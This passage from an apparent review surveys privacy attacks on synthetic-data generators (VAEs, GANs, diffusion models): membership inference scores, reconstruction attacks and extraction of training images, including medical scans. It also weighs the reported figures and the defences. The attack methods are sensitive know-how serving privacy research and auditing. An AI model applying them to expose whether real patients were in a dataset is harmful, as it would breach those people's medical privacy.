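When a check does find a close match, Pilgram and colleagues point out that it matters little if the real record would be hard to link to a person. A synthetic man of 45 with average blood pressure and no diagnoses may closely match hundreds of real patients without exposing any of them. Their panel agreed that reports on privacy should not rely on similarity measures alone, and recommended measuring what an attacker could learn about membership or hidden attributes.

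## Attacks that detect who was in the training data

The European Lighthouse on Safe and Secure AI (ELSA), a research network, runs the Health Privacy Challenge, in which blue teams build generators of synthetic gene expression data and red teams try to work out which patients were in the training data. CAMDA's *Annual International Conference on Critical Assessment of Massive Data Analysis*, which hosts the contest, describes the resistance of such generators to membership inference as "underexplored". The contest first ran in 2025, and ELLIS's *ELSA Health Privacy Challenge @ CAMDA* announced a second run for 2026. One of the contest's red teams attacked a conditional VAE.

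### With only the synthetic data

The organisers gave Tucker and colleagues synthetic data from four generators for each of two cohorts from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large research collection of tumour data. One cohort has 4,323 patients with ten types of cancer and the other has 1,089 patients with breast cancer. Tucker and colleagues report results only for the conditional VAE, which did not use differential privacy (DP) and whose synthetic patients overlapped the real ones most closely.

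Their basic attack uses two distances for each candidate. One is the distance to the nearest synthetic patient, and the other is the distance to the nearest person in a reference cohort of real patients who were not in the training data. The program divides each distance by a typical value, the 25th percentile for all candidates, and subtracts:

score = (reference distance ÷ typical reference distance) − (synthetic distance ÷ typical synthetic distance)

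A candidate at 1.2 times the typical distance from the reference cohort and 0.5 times the typical distance from the synthetic data scores 0.7 (1.2 − 0.5), which suggests that the candidate was in the training data. A patient with a very unusual tumour might be at twice the typical distance from both, and would score 0. The reference cohort therefore corrects for how isolated each person is, which distance to closest record does not do.

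The team then improved the attack by ignoring broad patterns that many patients share, such as those linked to cancer type. These patterns explain most of the variation in gene activity, and any competent generator reproduces them, so they reveal little about who was in the training data. In the larger cohort, the 100 directions along which patients differ most account for 91% of the variance. The improved attack removes these directions from every profile and compares what is left.

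Another version trains a second conditional VAE on the synthetic data as a stand-in for the original model. It measures the stand-in's reconstruction error on the tenth of each candidate's genes where the error is largest, and combines the result with the distance score.

| Cohort | Attack | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cancers | Basic distance | 0.825 | 38% | Average of 3 targets |
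| Ten cancers | Distance plus stand-in model | 0.840 | 48% | Average of 3 targets |
| Ten cancers | Shared patterns removed | 0.895 | 60% | One simulation |
| Breast cancer | Basic distance | 0.717 | 20% | Average of 10 targets |
| Breast cancer | Same subtype only | 0.709 | 35% | One simulation |

The AUC here is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member.

The figures of 60% and 35% each come from a single simulation with one random split of the patients. For the averaged results, Tucker and colleagues trained more VAEs of the same kind on random halves of the data, then compared each candidate's score with the scores typical of members and non-members. The rise from 38% to 60% therefore reflects a different test as well as a different attack, and Tucker and colleagues ask for confirmation. The best averaged result, 48%, is safer to quote. But to achieve it,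 an attacker would need to know the type of model and have enough similar data to train copies of it, which is more than someone who only downloads the synthetic table would have.

The result undermines the claim that smoothing hides individuals. The activity of individual genes varied less in the VAE's synthetic data than in the real data, as expected from a decoder that averages over similar patients. But removing the broad patterns made the attack stronger, so the variation that survived the smoothing still contained information about particular people.

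The attacks did less well on the breast cancer cohort, although its smaller size should make memorisation worse. Tucker and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the lack of a reference cohort. The larger dataset came with 824 reference patients, but according to *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, the breast cancer dataset was too small to set any aside. Without reference patients, removing the broad patterns left the AUC unchanged and lowered the true positive rate from 20% to 15%. The paper also gives identical results, to four decimal places, for three different basic attacks on the breast cancer data and doesn't explain why. This is another reason to treat the figures for that cohort with caution.

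The attack worked better when it compared each breast cancer patient only with synthetic patients of the same subtype. The team had instead expected this restriction to help most with the ten cancers, which are easy to tell apart. But a lung cancer patient's nearest synthetic neighbour is usually another lung cancer patient anyway, so the restriction changes little. The breast cancer subtypes overlap, so without the restriction the nearest neighbour often belongs to a different subtype and hides the patient's resemblance to synthetic patients of their own subtype. The attack could make this comparison because the synthetic data included subtype labels, which users of a conditional VAE's output normally want.

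Tucker and colleagues conclude that the risk of releasing a dataset depends partly on what other data an attacker can obtain. A table that resists attack today may become vulnerable once someone publishes a suitable reference cohort.

The attacker also needs the candidate's own gene expression profile. Anyone who has a tumour's profile probably already knows that the patient has cancer, so a successful attack would reveal that the patient's data went into the study but little about the diagnosis. Membership in an ordinary hospital table could reveal much more, because the attacker might know only someone's age, occupation and a few dates.

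### How often a flag is right

The chance that a flagged person was in the training data depends partly on what share of the attacker's candidates were members to begin with, so a true positive rate of 60% does not mean that this chance is 60%. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insurance company that checks new applicants against a hospital's public synthetic cancer data. If few applicants were ever patients there, most of the people the company checks are non-members, and wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces many false positives.

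Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people with an attack that identifies 60% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members:

| Share of candidates who are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 50 | 98% |
| 10% | 600 | 90 | 87% |
| 1% | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 100 | 6% |

The same attack is nearly conclusive for an attacker who already thinks there is an even chance of membership, but mostly wrong for one who searches a large population. A hospital employee who knows that a neighbour was treated on the right ward in the right year is close to the top row, while the insurer is probably near the bottom.

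Published tests tend to resemble the top row. *Community benchmarking* tests its generators by dividing each cohort into five parts and holding out one at a time, so about four in five candidates are members. Knowing that 98% of an attack's flags were right is therefore little help in judging a real attacker unless the share of members is also reported.

The attack can still do harm when members are a small share of the people tested. In the third row, a flag raises the probability of membership from 1% to 38%, which could justify a closer look at that person. The attacker can also require stronger evidence before flagging anyone. Suppose a stricter threshold found 30% of members and wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members. Among 10,000 people, 1% of them members, the attacker would flag 30 members and about 10 non-members, so about three-quarters of the flags would be correct.

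### With access to the model

Someone who has the whole VAE can run a candidate record through it many times and average the reconstruction errors. Training reduces these errors for the training records, so an unusually small average suggests that the candidate was one of them. *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks Against Generative Models* (Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau, 2019) introduced this attack and compared it with one that uses only generated images.

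The attack on generated images counts how many fall within a small distance of the candidate. If the model produces more images near its training records than elsewhere, members have higher counts. Hilprecht and colleagues usually generated a million images, so the attacker needs the decoder, or at least unlimited use of it. A published table with a few thousand rows would give far less precise counts.

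In each trial, they mixed 100 training images with 100 others and had the attack label the 100 highest-scoring images as members. They also tested whether it could tell which of two complete sets of 100 images came from the training data. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests. These are the results for VAEs:

| Training images | One image, from generated images | One image, with the whole model | Set of 100, from generated images | Set of 100, with the whole model |
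|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60% | 70% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Clothing | 54% | 57% | 90% | 99% |
| Small colour photographs | 52% | 99% | 73% | 100% |

Blurry output can make an attack on generated data fail even when the model has memorised its training records. The VAE's generated photographs were so blurry that nobody could identify the objects in them, and the attack that used them did barely better than guessing. But the reconstruction attack, which used the whole model, identified individual training photographs almost perfectly.

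The results for sets show that slight leaks about individual records can add up. On the clothing images, the attack on generated images was right 54% of the time about a single image but 90% of the time about a set of 100. Hilprecht and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the attack on sets to check whether a company trained a model on data it had no right to use. The same attack could reveal that a model's training data included a particular clinic's patients, even if the evidence about any one patient was weak.

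Hilprecht and colleagues deliberately made the models easy to attack. They trained each one on only 10% of the available images "to provoke overfitting". Giving the digit model more training images weakened both attacks:

| Digits used for training | One image, from generated images | One image, with the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 60% | 70% |
| 12,000 | 57% | 62% |
| 24,000 | 51% | 57% |

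With 24,000 digits, the attack on generated images had almost no success with individual images. The reconstruction attack remained somewhat better than guessing and still identified the right set of 100 in 98.5% of trials.

Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, had a similar effect. It makes it harder for the network to depend on details of single records. When Hilprecht and colleagues reduced the share of active units from the standard model's 90% to 50%, attack accuracy on single images fell from 60% to 51% with generated images and from 70% to 54% with the whole model, but the generated digits also became blurrier.

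The stronger results come from small training sets, but they are hard to dismiss for health data because many clinical cohorts, like the one in the anaesthesia study, have fewer than 6,000 people. An organisation with hundreds of thousands of ordinary records would have more reason to discount them.

The same study found GANs less exposed than VAEs when the attacker could see only generated images. On handwritten digits, the attack picked out the right set of 100 images in 75% of trials against GANs and in almost all trials against VAEs.

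### A perfect attack and one near chance

How much a VAE leaks can differ greatly between datasets. In *Assessing Differentially Private Variational Autoencoders Under Membership Inference*, Bernau, Robl and Kerschbaum (2022) ran the reconstruction attack on VAEs trained on face photographs and on motion-sensor readings. They measured success by average precision, which is roughly the share of records flagged as members that really are members, averaged over all thresholds. With equal numbers of members and non-members, guessing gives 0.5.

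On the face dataset, the attack scored a perfect 1 against the model trained without DP. The two versions of this dataset contained 1,906 and 2,773 photographs, and half of them went into training. The model reconstructed training faces much more accurately than new ones, so the errors separated the two groups completely. Its generated faces were not close to the real photographs by the researchers' similarity measure, so a search for near-copies among them could easily have found nothing.

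On the motion data, the same attack scored 0.52. The VAE trained on 10% of the data to reconstruct ten-second series of sensor readings from people doing activities such as walking, jogging and sitting. Bernau and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. The motion dataset has many more records for each activity, the activities are more evenly represented than the people in the face dataset, and sensor readings are ambiguous enough that the model learns general trends instead of exact values.

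A tight bottleneck is unlikely to be a fourth reason. The loss for the motion model gave the KL term a weight of 0.01 and the reconstruction error a weight of 50. The equivalent β depends on how the program scales the errors, but with a ratio of 1 to 5,000 the penalty on the rate was probably weak. The model still resisted the attack, which shows that a VAE can do so without much pressure to compress. This doesn't prove that the bottleneck is irrelevant, because the two experiments also differed in their data and networks.

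The 0.52 result applies to one attack and one error measure. Bernau and colleagues found no distance measure for motion data that worked as well as the one for faces. They also tried another published attack that uses the latent codes, and it did worse in all their experiments. These failures make the motion result more convincing, but a better attack might still succeed, and a few individuals could be exposed without it showing in the average.

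### Uneven protection in tables

Photographs and gene profiles contain hundreds or thousands of numbers per record. Most tables that organisations want to share have far fewer columns, and attacks on them tend to do much worse on average. People with rare values may be most at risk.

In *Synthetic Data*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) tested this on census data and Texas hospital records. As in the attack by Yao and colleagues, a classifier learns from copies of the generator trained with and without the target. Here it uses simple features of the synthetic tables, such as averages, category counts or correlations between columns.

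In each dataset, Stadler and colleagues targeted five people chosen at random and five outliers chosen by hand, such as patients with exceptionally high hospital charges. They measured protection by a "privacy gain". A gain of 1 means the attacker learns nothing about the target's membership from the synthetic table, and a gain of 0 means that publishing the synthetic table exposes the target as much as publishing the original would.

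The random targets had gains close to 1. Four of the five hospital outliers had gains below 0.8 with all three generators that lacked DP. One had a gain below 0.005 when the generator was a GAN, so the synthetic table gave this patient practically no protection against the attack. The most exposed outliers also varied with the generator and the features the attacker used, so an organisation could not have identified them reliably from the original table.

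The experiment tested only five people per group, and the outliers were the ones Stadler and colleagues expected to be vulnerable, so it cannot show how many patients are at risk. It does show that a particular person can have almost no protection even when average protection is good.

None of the generators in this study was a VAE, but part of the leak did not depend on the type of generator. Some of the software took its list of categories directly from the raw table, as in the lighthouse keeper's case, along with the range of each numerical column. A person with an extreme hospital bill therefore widened the range, and a bottleneck between encoder and decoder would not prevent this.

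### Audits that include tabular VAEs

Ward and colleagues ran a much larger audit, with 48 tables and nine generators, including the tabular VAE (TVAE) of Xu and colleagues. The attacks saw only the synthetic table and a reference sample of real records. For every synthetic table, the researchers ran a whole collection of attacks and reported the best result:

| Generator | Average best AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
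|---|---|---|
| TVAE | 0.551 | 4.4% |
| GAN for tables (CTGAN) | 0.544 | 3.9% |
| GAN with DP at ε = 1 (PATE-GAN) | 0.536 | 3.8% |
| Language model for tables (RealTabFormer) | 0.594 | 7.2% |

Even taken at face value, the result for TVAE is far below those for gene expression data. When such an attack flagged a record as a member, it would be right about 81% of the time if half the candidates were in the training data, but about 4% of the time if one in a hundred were.

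These figures may also overstate the leak. An ε of 1 limits the true positive rate to 2.7%, plus δ, at a 1% false positive rate, yet PATE-GAN's average is 3.8%. Ward and colleagues conclude that generators with DP can fail to protect people in practice. A software fault could explain the excess, but so could choosing the best attack after seeing the results.

A rough calculation shows how much luck could contribute. From a table with 1,000 rows, the audit would use 800 for training and keep 100 as known non-members. If ten attacks, the number ranked in the paper's results, gave everyone random scores independently of one another, the best of the ten would still have an expected AUC of about 0.55 and would on average rank about 3% of members above every non-member. TVAE's averages were similar, at 0.551 and 3.0%.

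Chance may not explain the whole result, because real attacks resemble each other and chance matters less in larger tables. But it still makes it hard to accept, as it stands, Ward and colleagues' claim that 2–5% of each generator's training records are "perfectly detectable". The same problem affects their finding that smaller training sets leak more (a correlation of −0.24), because chance matters more in small tables. Hilprecht and colleagues provide better evidence that smaller training sets leak more, since they changed the training size while keeping the type of data and model the same.

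TVAE's true positive rate also varied widely between tables. The standard deviation was 5.0 percentage points, larger than the average of 4.4%, so some tables must have had much higher rates.

Another recent test found no leak. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* describes an attack on clinical data generated by a VAE and by CTGAN for four diseases, including stroke. This attack also used copies of the generator that the attacker had trained. Its AUC was between 0.496 and 0.502 for every generator and disease. With 5% false positives, it found 4.6% to 5.2% of the members, about as many as guessing would find. The test was repeated with five random seeds and ten divisions of the data per seed, and every confidence interval for the AUC included 0.5.

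This is evidence in favour of VAEs, because it shows that a VAE trained on patient records without a formal privacy guarantee can produce data that reveal almost nothing about the typical patient, even under a serious attack. But an average could hide a few exposed people. In the experiment by Stadler and colleagues, randomly chosen people were also almost perfectly protected, while some outliers were not.

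A different attack might also have done better. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight types of attack on nine generators and 57 tables. The most successful attack had the highest AUC in only 16.2% of the runs, and different attacks often disagreed about who was a member. Combining their scores gave more consistent results than any single attack. An organisation that tries only one attack and sees it fail therefore has little evidence that its table is safe.

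### Inferring a hidden attribute

An attacker may care less about whether someone was in the training data than about a fact missing from what they know of that person, such as a diagnosis. A correct guess may come from general patterns, such as the link between smoking and lung disease, rather than from memorisation.

*SoK* (2026), a study of reconstruction attacks on synthetic tables, separates what a table reveals about its members from what general patterns reveal by comparing the attacker's success on people in the training data and people left out of it. If an attacker guesses a diagnosis correctly for 70% of members and 69% of similar non-members, almost all the success comes from general patterns. A rate of 70% against 55% would show that the table reveals something about its own members. The largest gaps, 13 to 20 percentage points, came from two older methods that edit real records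 by blanking out or swapping values. But generating new records does not reliably remove the risk, because, according to the study, high-capacity generators can also memorise individuals whose combinations of identifying details are rare.

Stadler and colleagues made a similar comparison for their five hospital outliers, using a generator based on a network of probabilities. The synthetic data almost perfectly protected the length of all five patients' hospital stays, but it protected their race little better than the original table did. In the case they examined more closely, this was because the attacker could already guess the patient's race fairly well from the other columns, and having the patient's record in the original table hardly helped.

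The studies that attacked VAEs directly tested membership, so they do not show how much a VAE's output reveals about the hidden attributes of people in the training data. Successful membership inference does not show this either, because an attacker who recognises a person's full record as a member already has every value in it.

### What makes a VAE more or less exposed

Access to the encoder seems to make the largest difference to an attack's success. It lets the attacker directly compare how well the model rebuilds different records. A VAE that appears safe when the attacker has only its generated images can offer no protection once the attacker has the whole model. An organisation that needs only synthetic data has no reason to release the encoder, although withholding it doesn't make the decoder safe.

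Attacks also tend to be weaker when the training set contains many similar records. Training on more digits weakened the attacks on Hilprecht and colleagues' VAEs, and the plentiful motion data resisted an attack that was perfect on a small collection of faces. Having many columns probably increases the risk. A profile of 978 genes gives a model many details to retain and an attacker many to check, which may partly explain why the attacks on gene expression data did so much better than the audits of ordinary tables. No study here varied only the number of columns, so this explanation is a guess.

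A VAE may also be partly protected by the poor quality of its output. An attack on generated images failed to detect the training data when the photographs were blurry, and stronger dropout reduced both the leak and the quality. Ward and colleagues also found that, across generators, higher-quality synthetic data was usually easier to attack. Improving a VAE so that it reproduces rare patients more faithfully could therefore make those patients easier to detect, and an organisation would have to repeat its attacks on the new version.

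There is little evidence on how β, the weight on the rate, affects these attacks. Hilprecht and colleagues varied the training size and dropout, and Tucker and colleagues varied the attack, but neither group reports how attack success changed with β. Their results show that attacks can detect who was in the training data despite an ordinary VAE's bottleneck, but not how much more protection a tighter bottleneck would give.

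## How GANs and diffusion models compare

Comparisons with other models give little support to the idea that the bottleneck keeps a VAE from memorising. If it did, GANs should memorise more, because they have no encoder and no penalty on information, but in several tests they leaked less than VAEs. Building a bottleneck into another kind of model should also reduce copying, yet medical image generators that contain a VAE have produced apparent copies of 31% to 48% of their training scans.

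### How each model learns from a record

A GAN's generator, unlike a VAE's decoder, has no direct contact with real records. It can still copy one, because output that closely resembles a real record is hard for the discriminator (the network that judges the output) to reject.

A diffusion model is a network that removes noise. During training, the program takes a record x, mixes it with random noise ε, and has the network f predict the noise. The loss for one record is

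loss = ‖ ε − f( √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε , t ) ‖²

Here t is the noise level, and a falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise) as t rises. Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it and recover the record, so this loss depends on the record's true values as directly as a VAE's reconstruction error does. To generate a new record, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A standard diffusion model has no short code. Its input is as long as the record and, at low noise levels, contains almost every detail of it.

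### Extracting pictures from image generators

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) showed that diffusion models can memorise training images. The developers of the image generator Imagen had reported that overfitting was not an issue, and some medical researchers had proposed using diffusion models to protect real images. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues mainly attacked Stable Diffusion, a public model trained on 160 million captioned images. They took the captions of the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates and generated 500 pictures from each caption. A model normally produces a different picture each time, so they flagged a picture as memorised if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical.

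"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" recovered over a hundred near-identical training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen, including photographs of identifiable people. That is a small yield from 175 million generated pictures, and the search favoured images that occurred many times in the training data, so it provides little evidence about the risk to a patient whose record occurs once. The paper also counted an image as extracted only if it closely matched a single training image, which excluded a new and perfectly recognisable portrait of Barack Obama.

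Nasr and colleagues also trained hundreds of diffusion models on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and found that diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted images from several newer systems and found that even those trained on de-duplicated data reproduced some images largely intact.

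Image autoregressive models leak more about their training images than diffusion models, which were previously the leakiest image generators. They build a picture in stages, each depending on the stages before it. Their design resembles the field-by-field decoders that can memorise a table with an empty code. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) identified 94.57% of the training images at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 6.38% for diffusion models under comparable attacks. They also extracted 698 training images from a single model.

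### A VAE inside a diffusion model

Latent diffusion applies the same method to codes instead of pixels, which takes much less computation. An autoencoder first learns to compress images into codes and rebuild the images from them. A diffusion model then learns to remove noise added to the codes of the training images. To make a new image, the diffusion model turns noise into a code and the autoencoder's decoder turns the code into an image.

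If the autoencoder is a VAE, the diffusion model in effect replaces its fixed Gaussian prior. Unlike that prior, the diffusion model learns where the training codes lie and can generate a new code almost identical to one of them. The detail lost in encoding limits how detailed the resulting copy can be, but does not prevent the copying.

In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), which *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published in 2025, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues tested how often this happens with medical scans. They used two widely available designs: MONAI, whose autoencoder is a VAE, and MedDiff, whose autoencoder uses codes from a learned list.

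To detect copies, they trained a separate network that gives similar lists of numbers to altered versions of the same scan (rotated, flipped or with different contrast) and dissimilar lists to different scans. For each training scan, they found the most similar scan in a validation set that was not used to train the generator. They took the 95th percentile of these similarities as the cut-off and counted any synthetic scan more similar than that to a training scan as a copy. They generated as many synthetic scans as there were training scans.

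| Scans | Training scans | Model | Training scans copied | Synthetic scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT, small regions around plaques | 242 | MedDiff | 43.8% | 91.7% |
| | | MONAI | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | MedDiff | 40.2% | 76.1% |
| | | MONAI | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | MedDiff | 24.8% | 37.3% |
| | | MONAI | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | MONAI | 32.6% | 54.5% |

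On average, the models copied 37.2% of the training scans, and 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies.

The cut-off probably inflates some of these figures. It is set so that 5% of training scans match a validation scan closely enough to exceed it. But for the heart and knee data, the synthetic set was about four times as large as the validation set, so each training scan had about four times as many chances of a close match. Even if every synthetic scan had been new, up to about 19% of the training scans could have appeared copied. The brain and X-ray data do not have this problem. When Dar and colleagues ran the detector on scans not used in training, it wrongly flagged 2.2% of brain scans and 5.9% of X-rays, far below the rates in the table.

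Two experts also graded some of the copies from the MONAI models. Of 25 heart scans, one expert judged 16 to be exact copies apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the other expert judged 22 to be. Of 50 X-rays, they judged only 6 and 13 to be exact. They considered most of the rest to be copies with small structural differences, such as a missing vessel or foreign object, and each expert rejected six.

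A lossy code would probably remove small vessels, but the diffusion model may also have failed to generate them. Losing such details doesn't make a patient anonymous. Dar and colleagues cite earlier work that matched chest X-rays of the same person taken at different times, even when the person's condition had changed.

### What reduced the copying

Randomly flipping and slightly rotating the X-rays during training cut the share copied by the model from 32.6% to 5.6%. On the heart scans, the same changes cut MONAI's share only from 40.5% to 36.0%. Longer training increased copying on every dataset, and smaller networks copied less on all but the heart scans.

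Training on more data lowered the percentage of images copied but not the number of people affected. With the same number of passes through the data, a model trained on 5,000 X-rays copied about 2,700 of them (54%), and a model trained on 20,000 copied about 3,500 (18%). An organisation that reports only the percentage could present this as an improvement.

Filtering out the copies afterwards is unreliable. Koeken, Ziller and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency*, tested filters with the same kind of cut-off on a generator of chest X-rays. The filters wrongly flagged 77% of real images from outsiders when applied to codes and 84% when applied to full images. They also missed some near-duplicates that the researchers had generated on purpose. Ten filters that differed only in their random seeds all agreed on 40% of synthetic images using codes and 29% using full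 images.

These failures are a reason for caution about any single detector, including the one Dar and colleagues used. However, they compared its results with hand-assigned labels and found that it had wrongly flagged only 5% to 15% of the new scans.

A smaller code does not necessarily make diffusion models safer either. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) describes diffusion models trained on codes of three lengths from the same autoencoder. Lengthening the code from 768 to 1,280 elements improved the generated shapes and reduced memorisation.

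However, *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* reports that attacks have been much less successful on latent diffusion than on diffusion in pixels, and that how strongly training regularises the codes substantially affects membership inference. Part of this apparent protection came from weak attacks that weighted every dimension of the code equally. Ignoring the dimensions that barely affect the decoder's output improved every attack the researchers tried, on every dataset.

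### Why diffusion models do not always copy

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly could only reproduce its training records. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, set out the formula behind this. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the best guess at the clean record behind a noisy input y is

guess(y) = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + … + w_N × x_N

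where each weight wₙ is proportional to exp( −‖y − xₙ‖² / 2s² ), and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The VAE's optimal decoder computes the same kind of average. The difference is that the VAE's weights come from bell curves that the encoder has learned, while these come from bell curves of a set width around the records themselves.

Suppose the training data contain only two ages, 60 and 70, and the noisy input is 64. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 years, the two records have almost equal weight and the best guess of the original age is 64.9. At a standard deviation of 2 the guess is 60.8, and at 1 it is 60.0. A VAE generates a record in one step, so if its encoder's bell curves overlap, the output can remain a blend of many people. A diffusion model keeps reducing the noise until one record has all the weight. A perfectly fitted diffusion model therefore copies a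 training record even where the optimal VAE decoder would blend several.

An attacker can also use the formula to test whether a record was in the training data. If the input is a training record, the best guess is close to the input, so the network predicts almost no noise. Rao and colleagues therefore treat an unusually small noise prediction as a sign of membership. The attack takes a single query, and it also works on latent diffusion models if the attacker has the encoder.

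Most diffusion models in use do not simply reproduce their data. The leading explanation is that training stops, or the network runs out of capacity, before the network reaches the perfect solution, which would reproduce the training data. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces (*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, 2025). They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training face was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

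The standard network produced good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of faces in the training set. It began to copy training faces after roughly 300 steps per face, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000. At these rates, a model trained on fewer than about 330 faces would begin to copy before its pictures were good.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed copying even when every step used the whole set, so that each face had appeared equally often whatever the set's size. How often each face appears in training therefore doesn't explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the function that fits the training set perfectly, which is very jagged at low noise levels when there are many records. Networks learn smooth functions first and reach the jagged one only after long training.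 If the training set exceeds a size that depends on the network, the network cannot represent that function.

The step counts will not carry over to other models, because the networks had at most 16 million parameters and a more common optimiser produced the same pattern in far fewer steps. The result also covers only one kind of memorisation, copies in the output. In these experiments, the gap between training and test loss opened before any copies appeared, so an attack based on the loss could identify which images were in the training data while the model's pictures still looked entirely new.

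The theory is unfinished. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, note that limited capacity, the course of training and network architecture have all been offered as explanations, but nobody knows how they interact. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) locates memorisation at intermediate noise levels. The example with two ages makes this plausible, because at high noise the model guesses a blend of the two ages, and at low noise it has already settled on 60 or 70.

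### Why the rankings disagree

When Hilprecht and colleagues attacked generated images, VAEs leaked more than GANs. Newer comparisons that include diffusion models do not produce one consistent order.

*No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues, 2026) describes training all three kinds of model on about ten images per class, using handwritten digits, retinal scans and abdominal CT images. For the privacy test, one class contained a single image. The researchers trained each model with and without that image, then estimated how much more densely the generated images clustered around it when the model had trained on it. This gives a rough memorisation score for one very exposed record.

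On the digits, all three models memorised the image when trained without differential privacy (DP), the VAE most of all. The VAE also produced the best pictures, with an FID (a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better) of 28, against 50 for the GAN and 67 for the diffusion model. It may therefore have leaked more partly because it fit the data more closely.

DP training removed the VAE's leak fastest but also degraded its output the most. At a noise level of 0.1, the VAE's FID rose to 109, while the GAN's rose only to 62. At higher noise levels, the accuracy of classifiers trained on the VAE's digits fell from about 60% to about 15%, while the accuracy of those trained on the GAN's digits rose from 40% to 50%.

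The comparison favours the GAN because only its discriminator received noise, as is usual for GANs, while every part of the other two models did. The privacy test is also extreme, because it leaves out the only example of a class. This removes the whole class, so the score partly measures whether the model was trained on that class at all.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Can Synthetic Images Replace Real Data?*, ran the same attacks on many generators, giving the attacker some known members and non-members to learn from. One attack compares a person's image with the synthetic images. Another examines a classifier trained on those images, and looks for people on whose real images it makes unusually small errors. These are the true positive rates at 1% false positives, across five settings of each model:

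| Data | What the attacker examines | GAN | VAE | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | Synthetic images | 3–5% | 11–27% | 9–25% |
| Skin conditions | Synthetic images | 3% | 5–10% | 4–7% |
| Chest X-rays | Synthetic images | 2–5% | 3–4% | 3% |
| Chest X-rays | Classifier trained on them | 17–35% | 51–69% | 9–46% |

The GAN leaked least on images of faces and skin, but the models' ranking on X-rays depended on the attack. Chung and colleagues explain that faces differ in many visible ways, so a synthetic face that resembles a training face stands out, while most chest X-rays look alike. They conclude that when data are as uniform as X-rays, sharing synthetic images may sometimes be safer than sharing a classifier.

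That conclusion is doubtful. Anyone who downloads the synthetic X-rays with their labels can train a similar classifier and attack it. If the classifier reveals more than half of the VAE's training patients, the images used to train it must also contain that information, and the attack on the images failed to find it.

The same experiments give rare direct evidence of how the bottleneck affects attacks. When Chung and colleagues raised the weight on the VAE's KL term from 0.0002 to 0.001, the true positive rate on synthetic images fell from 27% to 14% for faces and from 10% to 5% for skin conditions, but did not fall for X-rays. This supports the claim that a tighter bottleneck can reduce leakage, at least over this range. Every weight was far below the usual β of 1, though the scale depends on how the program measures reconstruction error.

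The reason for the fall is less certain. The paper's example pictures pair real images with synthetic variants, which suggests that some models may have generated their output from real images. If the VAE encoded real faces and decoded the results, a tighter bottleneck would have limited how much information each code carried, but not necessarily how much the decoder's weights had stored. The paper also gives identical average AUCs for faces and skin conditions, apparently by mistake, so its figures need confirmation.

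Dar and colleagues also compared model families, and their published abstract says that latent diffusion models memorise more than autoencoders and GANs. Their figures only partly support this. A model that generates the codes of a vector-quantised VAE one after another copied 50% of the heart scans, 58% of the knee scans and 40% of the brain scans, more than either diffusion model on all three. On X-rays, it produced no real copies because its images were too poor to resemble anyone's X-ray.

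Poor image quality does not explain every case in which a GAN copied little. Radiologists rated images from Dar and colleagues' X-ray GAN close to those from the diffusion model, and the few GAN images flagged as copies were false alarms. This is the best evidence that a generator with no direct contact with the records copies less, although it comes from one GAN on one dataset. It also covers only copying, and the census experiment by Yao and colleagues showed that a GAN can reveal a person without copying their record.

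## When noise in the encoder gives a provable guarantee

Releasing a record's code can satisfy differential privacy (DP) if every code gets the same, sufficiently large amount of random noise. An ordinary VAE does not guarantee this, because its encoder sets the amount of noise separately for each record. Even when the guarantee holds, it protects the person whose record is encoded, not the people whose records trained the decoder. Those training records are the only real records that influence a table generated from the prior. Protecting the people in them requires limiting what the decoder's weights retain, as DP training does.

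### The encoder as a Gaussian mechanism

The Gaussian mechanism is a standard way to release numbers under differential privacy. It adds Gaussian noise with a spread that is large compared with the sensitivity, which is the farthest the numbers could move if the input changed. A VAE's encoder does almost the same thing when it adds noise to the mean it computes, but two features of an ordinary encoder rule out a privacy guarantee.

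Nothing limits the encoder's means. If one patient's mean is 50 and everyone else's is near 0, a code near 50 identifies that patient. The spread also depends on the record. If two patients have the same mean but spreads of 0.01 and 1, a code at the mean is 100 times as likely for the first patient in one dimension, and 10²⁰ times as likely in ten dimensions.

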